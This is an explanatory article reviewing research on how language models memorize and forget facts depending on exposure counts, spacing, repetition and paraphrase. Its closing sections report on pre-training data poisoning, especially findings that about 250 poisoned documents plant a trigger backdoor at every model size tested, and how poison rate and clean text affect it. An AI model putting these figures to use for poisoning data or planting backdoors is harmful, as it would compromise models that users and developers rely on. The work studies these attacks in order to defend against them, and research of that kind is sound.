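The log probability jumped after each exposure and fell until the next one, but rose overall across the ten exposures. It rose most for sentences taken from the passage and least for those that combined statements. The first exposure added the most, and the later ones added roughly equal amounts.

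The 7-billion-parameter model gained more per exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model at the same learning rate, which helps explain why larger models need fewer copies to memorize a text. The evidence that larger models also forget less is mixed. At the middle checkpoint, both models lost what they had gained from word-for-word copies at nearly the same proportional rate, but the larger model lost what it had gained from paraphrases more slowly.

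The model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens learned no more from an exposure than the one trained on 170 billion, even when both had the same learning rate. The researchers suggest that larger datasets help because more facts appear often enough to be learned, not because the model gets better at absorbing them. The result also makes it less likely that the weaker memorization in Wei and colleagues' larger corpus came from a change in how much the model learned from each copy.

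### How fast a gain fades

Retention fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of steps, it was close to a straight line:

retention(*t*₁) − retention(*t*₂) ≈ *a* × log₁₀(*t*₂/*t*₁).

For word-for-word copies in the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant *a* was 0.25, so the model lost a quarter of the original gain with each tenfold increase in the time since the last exposure. According to the fitted line, about 60% of the gain remained after 100 steps and 35% after 1,000.

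The decay constant was lower, at 0.20, for the model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its lower learning rate, because the difference disappeared when they trained all the checkpoints at the same rate.

They describe the forgetting as a power law, but a straight line against the logarithm of time is a different curve. A decaying power law never reaches zero, whereas the straight line does, and their next argument depends on the line reaching zero.

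### The longest interval at which a fact can build up

Chang and colleagues extended the line to the point where none of the gain would remain, which for the case above is after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. They call this interval the *learnability threshold* and argue that a model can't learn a fact that recurs at longer intervals, however long training lasts, because each gain is gone before the next exposure. Facts that recur more often accumulate probability until the model begins to state them, starting with the most common ones.

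A limit on the interval between exposures is also a limit on the fact's share of the data. If a fact appears once in 200 billion tokens, a larger sample of the same data contains more copies, but they are still 200 billion tokens apart. Once the interval is short enough, gains add up and the number of exposures matters. A limit of 105 billion tokens corresponds to about 10 occurrences in a training run of 1 trillion tokens and about 140 in a run of 15 trillion.

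The estimate varies widely with the conditions. These are the intervals at which the model would lose its whole gain on sentences taken from the passages:

| Model | Tokens per batch | Word-for-word copies | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, after 170 billion tokens | 4 million | 102 billion tokens | 219 billion |
| 7 billion, after 500 billion | 4 million | 105 billion | 234 billion |
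| 7 billion, after 1.5 trillion | 4 million | 389 billion | 1.1 trillion |
| 1 billion, after about 500 billion | 4 million | 40 billion | 13 billion |
| 7 billion, after 500 billion | 0.26 million | 2.8 billion | 2.8 billion |

Shrinking the batch by a factor of 16 shortened the interval from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Measured in training steps, it fell much less, from about 25,000 to 11,000. This suggests that forgetting depends more on the number of updates than on the amount of text in them. In Gu and colleagues' small models, however, changing the batch size made little difference to which biographies the model learned. The smaller batch that shortened the interval also produced larger gains per exposure, so a shorter interval doesn't necessarily mean the model ends up knowing less.

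The main weakness is the extrapolation. Chang and colleagues observed forgetting for only about 1,500 steps, and they never inserted a fact at intervals close to 25,000 steps. If forgetting levels off, as it did when Tirumala and colleagues inserted a batch once, some of the gain may survive any interval. Wei and colleagues' timing runs are consistent with a limit, since the early copies faded in a 1-billion-parameter model that trained on about 75 billion tokens after the last of them. But their 8-billion-parameter model still showed slight traces of texts with four copies in 500 billion tokens, which were about 60,000 steps apart on average.

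Even if the limit exists, a fact that recurs slightly more often than the limit requires may still be too weak for the model to state. Chang and colleagues measured probabilities, not what the models wrote. Gu and colleagues' threshold for recall, extrapolated to 7 billion parameters, is about once in 10 billion tokens, ten times as often as the limit requires.

### Facts in real training data

Before researchers could follow single exposures, they compared finished models with their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. In models with up to 176 billion parameters, accuracy rose with the number of these documents. To test whether the relationship was causal, they removed the documents relevant to a subset of questions, about 30% of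 the dataset, trained a new model, and concluded that it was. They also estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on rare facts. That estimate now looks too pessimistic, because Calderon and colleagues found few Wikipedia facts missing from the largest models.

*From Data to Knowledge* includes a formula for how recall depends on the number of occurrences, *x*. Its fitted version is

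probability of a correct answer = 1 − 0.88/(1 + *x*)ᵅ,

where a larger α means that the model learns more from each occurrence. *From Data to Knowledge* reports α for eight models trained on the same Wikipedia text. For a model with the Llama design and 360 million parameters, α is 0.120, which implies a 50% chance of a correct answer after about 110 occurrences. The 208-million-parameter version needs about 240, and a GPT-2 design of the same size needs about 840. These figures are rough, because the formula gives probabilities that are too low for the most common facts. The larger models' advantage was mainly on facts with fewer than about 1,000 occurrences.

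The researchers also tested the models during training and grouped facts by how often they had occurred so far. In the later stages, recall for a given number of occurrences changed little. A fact with 16 occurrences by the halfway point has twice the share of one that reaches 16 only at the end, so this stability suggests that count matters more than share. But the learning rate was also falling, which slows forgetting, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the effects of count and share.

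*LMEnt* tested a 1-billion-parameter model every 20,000 steps and compared its answers with the facts that had appeared in the training data since the previous test. The model learned frequent facts more often, but it also forgot them more often. It lost 5.2% of the facts that had occurred more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had occurred 1 to 10 times. It may have forgotten frequent facts more often partly because it had learned more of them, and a model can only forget facts it has learned.

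Some occurrences are also more useful than others. In *LMEnt*, among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had more passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a description such as "the 47th president". Larger models outperformed smaller ones mainly on facts with at least 100 occurrences, the reverse of the pattern in *From Data to Knowledge*. The results may differ because *LMEnt* required the model to produce the answer, whereas *From Data to Knowledge* let it choose among given answers, which can reveal weaker knowledge.

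In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested how much the most recent exposures matter. They chose facts that OLMo 2 models had just learned, went back to the previous checkpoint (500 steps earlier for the 1-billion-parameter model and 150 for the 7-billion-parameter one) and replaced every document in between that mentioned both the subject and the answer. After retraining, the models knew fewer of the facts, but their accuracy was still 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. When they moved such documents to an earlier part of training, the models learned more of the corresponding facts sooner, though not all of them.

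So recent exposures help, but the models also relied on something else, perhaps earlier exposures or indirect evidence. Replacing every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer stopped the learning completely, but this required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Counting only documents that mention both therefore leaves out some of the text that models learn a fact from.

### Exposures needed per fact

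The number of exposures a fact needs also depends on the numerical precision used in training. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) trained small models on biographies of invented people who appeared from 1 to 256 times. They compared a standard 16-bit number format with a simulated version of NVFP4, a 4-bit format. The 4-bit models needed 1.32 times as many exposures to reach the same recall when trained on biographies alone, and 1.52 times as many when the biographies were mixed into web text. Average test loss differed by only 0.5% and 2% respectively, because rare facts contribute so little to it.

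Rounding to 4 bits adds noise to the gradient. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so noise makes the estimate larger and the useful part of the step smaller. The noise also enters the update. When Lu and Zhang injected artificial noise to separate the two effects, noise in the update caused about two thirds of the harm, and a higher learning rate didn't remove it. Switching to 16 bits for the last fifth of training didn't help the model recall facts that appeared only before the switch.

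According to their analysis, when a model is trained with Adam, how much each exposure changes the parameters depends on the gradients from all the other text. Exposures are therefore not fully independent, and the same exposure can have a different effect in a different training mixture.

The experiment also works as a rough test of dilution, although Lu and Zhang didn't design it as one. The main biography-only runs used about 65 million tokens. The mixed runs used 72 million tokens of biographies out of 1 billion, so web text diluted the biographies about 14-fold. The gap in recall between the two number formats is widest where recall rises most steeply. That point ended up at 2 to 4 exposures per fact with biographies alone, but was at 32 in the mixture. In the mixed runs, the models rarely learned facts seen eight times or fewer, and recall rose mostly between 10 and 100 exposures.

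A 14-fold dilution therefore raised the number of exposures needed roughly tenfold, which is much closer to a share rule than to a count rule. But the two sets of runs used different tokenizers, and the models trained on the mixture also had to learn ordinary prose. Those models had only about 40 million parameters, so limited capacity, as well as forgetting, could have contributed to the increase.

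### The same exposures at different times

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, offer a theory of which patterns a model retains when it forgets continually. In their theory, each exposure strengthens a pattern, and every training step weakens all patterns by a fixed fraction. In a short training run, a pattern's strength depends on how many exposures have accumulated. In a long run, its strength settles at a level that depends on its frequency, and further training at the same frequency doesn't raise it.

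They tested the effect of timing in a small network that had to learn which of eight labels belonged to each of 512 identifiers. Every run used the same 153,600 examples over 600 steps, including 55,512 extra examples of a chosen group of identifiers. Only the position of the extra examples changed. When weight decay shrank the parameters by 1.2% per step, the network gave the correct label these average probabilities at the end:

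| Position of the extra examples | Chosen group | Other identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Spread evenly | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Late | 0.72 | 0.14 |

The network retained examples from late in training better, as in Wei and colleagues' timing runs. But it did worse on the other identifiers, which appeared less often near the end.

Without weight decay, the difference between early and late placement was only 0.02 for the chosen group. The decay in the table is also extremely strong, whereas the ordinary settings Lu and Zhang used shrink the parameters by at most 0.01% per step. In language models, most forgetting probably comes from updates on other text, which Gao and colleagues didn't study separately. The size of the effect therefore doesn't carry over to pre-training.

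If knowledge fades gradually, a developer could repeat a text just before the model forgets it. *When to Review* (2026) describes such a method, adapted from flashcard software. The method uses the model's loss on a text to measure how well the model remembers it, and waits longer before repeating texts that the model remembers better.

### Exact copies and paraphrases

Chang and colleagues found that exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, even on reworded sentences and sentences that combined several statements. But the 7-billion-parameter model generally forgot the copies faster. At 500 billion tokens, the decay constants for sentences from the passages were 0.25 with copies and 0.21 with paraphrases. A thousand steps after the insertions stopped, the overall improvement was about the same with both methods. With paraphrases, the model predicted reworded sentences almost as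 well as the originals.

The 1-billion-parameter model showed no such advantage. At the middle checkpoint, it forgot paraphrases slightly faster than copies. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) similarly reports that paraphrases helped models with 7 billion parameters or more and slightly harmed one with 1 billion. In the larger models, performance improved for about 20 exposures to the same text and then fell sharply, while with paraphrases it improved for about 40. The benefit of paraphrases also depended on batch size. In batches of 256, exact copies worked nearly as well as paraphrases overall and better for learning individual facts, perhaps because the other text in a large batch limits overfitting.

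In experiments with *FictionalQA*, a dataset about invented events, language models memorized structured fact sheets fastest but improved least on questions about the facts in them. They learned more usable knowledge from varied documents, such as news articles and blog posts. Because the set of fact sheets was smaller, the models saw it more times, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of style from that of repetition. The models also improved on questions about events they hadn't trained on, so some of the improvement came from learning what such material is generally like.

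A model that starts failing questions about a fact may still have kept much of what it learned. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty facts one after another. In 54 cases where the training text had repeated the same statements, the model later failed every question about the fact. In the median case, the model still kept 69% of the original gain in the statement's log probability.

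More paraphrases don't necessarily help a model supply a fact in a new format. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested facts that had appeared in a model's training only as plain statements. At first, the model could supply none of them in a list format. When 5% of the facts in training, none of them tested, also appeared in request forms, the model could supply 38% of the tested facts. When that 5% appeared in extra paraphrased statements instead, it could supply only 0.3%. The tested facts had no additional exposures in either case, so the difference came from what the model had learned about answering requests.

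## Is a repeated example worth as much as a new one?

The exposure count includes repeats, so ten copies of one text count the same as ten different texts that show the same pattern. Which teaches a model more depends on what it should learn. A model needs to see the same passage repeatedly, often 16 times or more, before it can recite it. Different texts are more useful for getting better at predicting German or solving equations, because the model needs to learn things that also apply to text it hasn't seen, and a second copy of a text adds no information.

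Researchers measure that more general learning by computing the loss on *held-out* text, which comes from the same source as the training data but is never used for training. The model is *overfitting* if more training lowers its loss on the training text but raises its loss on the held-out text.

### A small subset repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, made the first systematic study of how repeated data affects the rest of a model's learning. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens. In the main runs, 90% of the tokens were new text and 10% came from a small subset that the researchers repeated. The repeated share stayed at 10%, so a subset repeated more times had to be smaller. It could be 1% of the data repeated 10 times, or 0.01% repeated 1,000 times.

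Held-out loss rose only a little when the subset was repeated a few times or very many times, but it rose a lot for numbers of repeats in between. The worst case for a model with 800 million parameters was about 100 repeats of 0.1% of the data, which made it predict new text only about as well as a model half its size. Leaving out a tenth of the training data would have done much less harm. The most harmful number of repeats fell with model size, from about 1,200 for models with 10 million to 100 million parameters to about 120 for models with around a billion.

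Repeated text hurt the models' ability to copy even more. Hernandez and colleagues measured the loss on the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, with the paragraph repeated 11 times in a row. When repeated text made up 3% of the training tokens, general loss rose by at most as much as if the model were 1.15 times smaller, but copying got worse by as much as if it were up to three times smaller. The repeats also weakened *induction heads*, small circuits that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Copying works the same way for any text, so the researchers see the decline in copying as a sign that the model had shifted from general rules to memorization.

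They suggest that memorizing the subset uses up capacity. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of roughly 2.0 nats per token (the unit for loss in natural logarithms), and a model half its size has a loss of about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly but becomes as bad as the smaller one at everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98,

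which is slightly below 2.0. Training on average loss can therefore favour memorizing the subset even at that price. Gu and colleagues' theory of facts and web text involves the same kind of trade.

On this account, the harm peaks at an intermediate number of repeats because the subset has to be small enough to memorize but large enough to take up much of the model's capacity. As a rough check, Allen-Zhu and Li's estimates imply that an 800-million-parameter model can store up to 1.6 billion bits. At a loss of 2.0 nats, or about 2.9 bits, per token, a subset repeated 10 times has a billion tokens and contains 2.9 billion bits, which is too much to memorize. With 1,000 repeats, the subset contains 29 million bits, or about 2% of capacity. With 100 repeats, it contains 290 million bits, which is 18% of capacity, or perhaps 36% because models store less after only 100 exposures. Even 36% would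 leave most of the capacity free, so lack of room may not explain all the damage.

The share of repeated text mattered as well as the number of repeats. At the worst number of repeats, the 800-million-parameter model performed like a model half its size when repeated text made up 10% of its training tokens, and like a model a tenth of its size at 50%. One reason, based on the arithmetic above, is that memorizing 10% of the tokens can compensate for a rise in loss of up to 0.22 nats on the rest, while memorizing 3% can compensate for only 0.06. However, every run had 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the same number of copies would do as much damage in a longer run.

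Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that repeating data only twice could noticeably harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. But in their set-up, a model that large would have trained on less than one token per parameter, and they expected the damage to be smaller if models were trained for longer.

### The declining value of a repeat

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues repeated the whole dataset instead of a small part. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters and found that a few passes over the same data did almost no harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a held-out loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens.

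They proposed a formula that converts repeated data into an equivalent amount of new data. If a dataset has *U* distinct tokens and the model repeats it *R* times after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − exp(−*R*/*R*\*)),

where *R*\* sets how quickly repeats lose their value. Fitting the formula to their runs gave an *R*\* of about 15.4.

For a dataset of 10 billion tokens, four passes (*R* = 3) are worth about 37 billion new tokens, nearly as much as the 40 billion the model processes. In sixteen passes the model processes 160 billion tokens, but these are worth only about 106 billion new ones. The total never exceeds 164 billion, no matter how many passes the model makes.

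In this formula, repeating data can stop helping, but it can't make held-out loss rise. The loss did rise in some runs, but Muennighoff and colleagues excluded the ones they could identify from the fit, reasoning that a developer can stop training when the loss levels off. Later researchers wanted to predict when that would happen. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), for example, models the training loss separately from the gap between training and test loss, so it can describe a test loss that falls and then rises.

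### When repeats become harmful

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the declining value of repeats with a separate cost. In their formula, a repeated token helps as much as a new one, but repetition also adds an overfitting penalty:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))ᵝ + penalty.

*N* is the number of parameters, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. The next two terms are the loss added by having a small model and the loss added by having limited data. In the simplest version, the penalty is a constant times *R* × *N*/*U*, so it grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to the amount of distinct data. In a more flexible version, which fits better, doubling the number of repeats multiplies the penalty by about 3.2, doubling the model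 size multiplies it by about 2.5, and doubling the distinct data divides it by about 1.8.

The table applies their fitted values to models trained on 200 million distinct tokens. It adds the penalty to the loss due to limited data and leaves out the terms that repetition doesn't affect.

| Passes | Cost of limited data | Penalty, 250 million parameters | Sum | Penalty, 500 million | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
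| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 1.23 | 1.66 |

Of these options, eight passes are best for the smaller model and four for the larger one. The smaller model performs much better with sixteen passes than with one, but the larger model performs worse.

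The formula also changes the advice on how to use a fixed computing budget. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models and more passes, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes. In Lovelace and colleagues' test with 500 million distinct tokens, a 2.2-billion-parameter model that made three passes reached a perplexity of 17.7. A 950-million-parameter model that made seven passes, the best choice according to the older formula, reached 19.3. Lovelace and colleagues trace the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff and colleagues had taken from other researchers' experiments. With constants fitted to Muennighoff and colleagues' own runs, the older formula also favours larger models.

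How much repetition a model tolerates also depends on the training settings. Weight decay makes it harder for a model to fit the details of particular texts. When Lovelace and colleagues made it ten times as strong, the penalty constant in the simplest version fell by about 70%, although models that made only one pass did worse. In experiments on limited data, Xu and colleagues got a held-out loss of 3.88 from a 257-million-parameter model when they tuned only the number of passes and kept weight decay at its standard value. Tuning the weight decay, learning rate and number of passes together lowered the loss to 3.42.

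Xu and colleagues also trained models on altered copies of each text, with random tokens masked out, alongside the originals. With 200 million to 400 million distinct tokens, this helped about as much as having 30% more distinct text. So a repeat can be worth more if it's altered, though the altered copies required extra computation.

Lovelace and colleagues based their formula on models with up to about a billion parameters and no more than 16 passes over the data, and nobody has confirmed it for the largest models. The formula also covers only training in which the whole dataset is repeated. Developers more often repeat a scarce source, such as text in a small language, while the rest of the data is new.

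### Repeating only the scarce data

Models tolerate more repeats when new text comes between them. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 models on mixtures of scarce and plentiful data, such as limited German with unlimited English. The best number of repeats for the scarce data rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20.

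They found that the number of repeats determined when overfitting began, and German's share of the mixture mattered only through its effect on that number. The same share could be safe with a large German dataset and harmful with a small one. This is evidence for a count rule, but it concerns harm from repetition rather than how well a model remembers a text. The best number of repeats also rose in longer runs, which contain more English, so diluting the German data seems to protect against overfitting.

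In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens of web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Held-out loss began to rise only after about 64 passes over the small dataset, or about 32 when that dataset came at the end of pre-training instead of in a separate stage. Lovelace and colleagues' formula would predict a very large penalty for so many passes over so little text, but these models had already learned from billions of other tokens.

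Mixing new web text into the fine-tuning stage improved results on the target data further, by as much as having up to 1.87 times as much target data would have. The models saw the target data the same number of times, but it made up a smaller share of the fine-tuning stage. Its share of the whole run stayed the same, because Kotha and Liang shortened pre-training to keep the total length constant. Dilution weakened verbatim memorization in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but here it helped models generalize to new text.

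The value of a repeat also depends on the kind of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) mixed web text with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, and repeated only the specialized source. The best number of passes was 5 or 6 for mathematics, 4 or 5 for code, and 3 or 4 for Wikipedia and medical text. It was higher for sources with a lower loss, meaning text that is easier to predict. When the researchers kept a source's share constant and replaced new text with repeats, up to four passes did little harm for mathematics, but Wikipedia results got clearly worse after more than two.

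The best number of passes barely changed with the amount of distinct text. The specialized source's distinct tokens equaled between 2.5% and 10% of the training budget, so five passes over them would make up between 12.5% and 50% of the mixture. Here too, the number of repeats predicted overfitting better than the share did.

These limits are far below those of Sedova and colleagues, and it isn't clear why. The learning-rate schedule probably isn't the reason, since Li and colleagues used a constant rate in their main runs, and in their tests a constant rate allowed the most repeats. The specialized text usually made up a larger share of their mixtures, but that share had little effect within the range they tried.

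Li and colleagues also found that, with mathematics at a constant share of the training data, four passes over the mathematics instead of one barely changed the model's loss on news and scientific papers. The broad damage that Hernandez and colleagues found may therefore require many more repeats.

### What a count needs to specify

A figure such as "50 exposures" is little help in predicting what a model will learn unless we also know whether the exposures are identical. A model that sees one worked equation fifty times may learn to recite it, while a model that sees fifty different equations may learn the method. Paraphrases fall somewhere in between. Removing exact copies isn't enough to prevent overfitting, since Li and colleagues cite evidence that texts with the same meaning can also cause it.

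A source's share of the training data can stay the same while the number of repeats changes. If a source has 120 million distinct tokens and makes up 10% of a 9.6-billion-token training run, the model sees it eight times. In a trial run one sixteenth as long, at the same share, the model sees only half of the source, so the trial can't reveal any harm from repetition.

Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) showed in *Repetition Mismatch* that short trials mislead developers choosing a data mixture, because a short trial repeats a scarce source fewer times than the full run does. With Wikipedia articles as the scarce source, they used a trial with one sixteenth of the tokens to estimate the best share of web text for a 1.17-billion-parameter model, and the estimate was off by 85 percentage points. When they also cut the Wikipedia dataset to a sixteenth, so that the number of repeats matched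 the full run, the error fell to 10 points. For their smallest model, with 30 million parameters, matching the repeats increased the error from a single short trial.

The effect of model size depends on whether the training data grows with the model. Li and colleagues found that the best number of passes fell towards one as they enlarged the model and kept the amount of training data constant. When they increased the data in proportion to the model, the best number rose slightly. Sedova and colleagues' results fit this pattern. With 50 million distinct German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. The larger model trained on about five times as much text, so both shares come to roughly 20 repeats. A number of repeats that is safe for a small model can therefore harm a larger one trained on the same amount of data,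 but it may stay safe if the new text in the mixture grows with the model.

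## Do a fixed number of poisoned documents suffice at every model size?

A fixed number of poisoned documents was enough to teach one simple behaviour at every model size tested. Souly and colleagues used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on about 22 times as much text as the smallest. This is the strongest evidence that the number of exposures can determine what a model learns.

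Earlier work on poisoned pre-training data assumed that an attacker controls a share of it. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, mostly poisoned 0.1% of the data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then fine-tuned them into chatbots. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after fine-tuning. The simplest, in which a trigger makes the model produce gibberish, clearly worked with 0.001% of the data poisoned, or a million tokens, but not with 0.0001%.

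If an attacker needed to poison 0.1% of the training data, a run of 260 billion tokens would require 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the average length that Souly and colleagues used. But Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so a fixed share of the data was also a fixed count, and their results are consistent with an attacker needing either one.

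### Seventy-two training runs

Souly and colleagues reused the gibberish behaviour because they could measure it at any point in pre-training, without fine-tuning the model first. Every poisoned document paired the same trigger with different random text, so the 250 exposures were different examples of one pattern, unlike the identical copies used in most memorization experiments.

The researchers trained models of four sizes on compute-optimal amounts of data, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double those amounts. This gave eight combinations of model size and data, with datasets ranging from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions and used three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

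Each model continued 300 ordinary text excerpts with and without the trigger, and the attack's effect was measured as the increase in the output's perplexity when the trigger was present. Text was already visibly degraded at an increase of 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, the average increase at the end of training was above 200 at every model size.

The backdoor also appeared after similar numbers of poisoned documents. The values in the table's last column are approximate chart readings from a summary by Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

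| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Poisoned documents seen when the effect took off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 150 to 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 100 to 200 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 100 to 125 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 100 to 125 |

Poisoning the largest model took no more documents than poisoning the smallest, and perhaps fewer. If the effect depended on the poisoned share of the training data, and the smallest model needed 250 documents, the largest would have needed about 5,400. With 250 documents, the effect was weakest in the smallest model, where perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 in the two largest. With 500 documents, the curves for all four sizes overlapped.

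Larger models may also learn more from each poisoned document, so only the runs with half and double the data at a fixed model size test the effect of dilution alone.

### How much dilution could have mattered

In the 600-million-parameter model, the effect began to rise sharply after about 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the dataset had 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, it did so after about 100 to 200 at 20, 40 and 80 billion tokens. If the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, four times as much data would have required four times as many poisoned documents.

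These runs rule out a pure share rule over this range, but not a weaker effect of dilution. If the effect again depends on *n*/*D*ᵇ, the number of documents needed grows in proportion to *D*ᵇ. In the smallest model, 100 poisoned documents failed with 6 billion training tokens, and 250 succeeded with 24 billion. The number needed therefore rose by less than a factor of 2.5 while the data grew fourfold, so *b* is below about 0.66.

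The timing suggests a lower limit on *b*. If the number of poisoned documents needed rose from 150 to 250 over the fourfold range, *b* would be about 0.37. But *b* could be zero, since the charts show no clear trend.

Even a small *b* would matter in a much longer training run. These experiments used at most 40 training tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 1,900 for Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows how many poisoned documents it would take to match the effect of 250 in a 140-billion-token run if a developer trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

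| Value of *b* | Documents needed |
|---|---|
| 0 (count) | 250 |
| 0.37 | about 1,400 |
| 0.66 | about 5,500 |
| 1 (share) | about 27,000 |

This extrapolates from a fourfold range to a more than hundredfold range, so it only illustrates how much uncertainty the experiments leave. But even 5,500 documents would make up just 0.00006% of the training data.

The doses of 100, 250 and 500 were also too far apart to detect a small shift in the threshold. If a larger dataset raised the number needed from 120 to 200, for example, 100 documents would still fail and 250 would still succeed. Runs with 125, 150 and 200 poisoned documents would better test whether the threshold moves.

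### Different poison rates in an existing model

Souly and colleagues also tested a different unwanted behaviour, resuming the training of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from halfway through its original run. After the trigger, the model was supposed to switch from English to German, a specific change in the output rather than gibberish. They measured the *attack success rate*, the percentage of triggered inputs on which the model shows the unwanted behaviour.

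Each run lasted 300 steps, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5.0%. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so a run at 0.1% included about one poisoned sequence per step and about 300 in total. A run at 5.0% reached the same count after six steps. Attack success rates were similar at equal counts of poisoned sequences, even though the runs with lower poison rates had trained on far more clean text by then.

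The researchers also searched for a formula to describe the Pythia results, and the one they found didn't include dataset size. They caution that many formulas could fit equally well over the range they studied.

However, the poisoned sequences in these runs were never far apart. Even at 0.1%, the model saw one about every 2 million tokens. In the 13-billion-parameter run with 250 documents, the average gap was about a billion tokens, or 500 times as long. The Pythia runs therefore support a count rule when the model has little time to forget between exposures. The evidence that the rule holds when exposures are widely spaced comes from the models trained from scratch.

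### Many poisoned examples in one batch

In another set of Pythia runs, Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches came up (every step, every second step or every fifth). For a given share, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples however often the poisoned batches came up, but it needed more examples when the share was higher.

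The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A batch that is half poison contains 512 poisoned examples but produces only one update, while five batches that are one-tenth poison contain about as many poisoned examples and produce five updates. The second arrangement worked better, which is consistent with their explanation.

This would make the number of poisoned steps a better measure than the number of poisoned examples. The two numbers are nearly equal when poison is rare, because a batch then usually contains at most one poisoned document. Souly and colleagues expect poison to be rare in realistic attacks, and they leave the idea about gradient steps for future work.

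In this experiment, each poisoned example was less effective when poisoned examples made up a higher share of the data, so diluting them with clean data did not harm the attack. The relationship may reverse when poison is very sparse. In fine-tuning with 500 poisoned examples, Clarke and colleagues found that adding clean data weakened the effect once batches averaged fewer than one poisoned example.

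### Clean text before and after the poison

Dilution adds clean text before, between and after the poisoned examples, and the text in each position could have a different effect. To test the effect of clean text that comes before the poison, Souly and colleagues took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a run of about 143,000 steps. They trained each checkpoint on ten fully poisoned batches at the same learning rate.

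All three models had a high attack success rate after four batches, although the last had already trained on four times as much clean text as the first. With the learning rates from the original run, they needed roughly the same number of batches, but the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier. So more clean training beforehand didn't make the model harder to poison. Chang and colleagues similarly found that a model learned about as much from each exposure to an invented fact late in pre-training as it did early on.

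When the researchers continued training on clean data alone, the backdoor's attack success rate slowly fell. In one test, they trained the last checkpoint on five poisoned batches and then on clean text for the remaining 995 steps. The decline was roughly linear in the logarithm of the number of steps, the same pattern Chang and colleagues found when their models forgot invented facts.

The speed of the decline depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier batches. They compared three mixtures, all of which had produced an attack success rate of almost 100%. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 clean steps. Backdoors with similar success rates just after poisoning can therefore fade at different rates. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor last.

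Slow decay could eventually limit the count rule. If 250 documents are placed at random, the last one comes, on average, about a billion tokens before the end of a 260-billion-token run, but about 60 billion tokens before the end of a 15-trillion-token run. The gaps between documents grow by the same factor. The 3,000 clean steps on Pythia covered only about 6 billion tokens, so they don't show how much of a backdoor would survive such long gaps.

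### Does the backdoor survive later training?

A model released as an assistant goes through fine-tuning and other training after pre-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive a realistic version of this process. In their 72 main runs, success means that the trigger worked in a model that had only been pre-trained.

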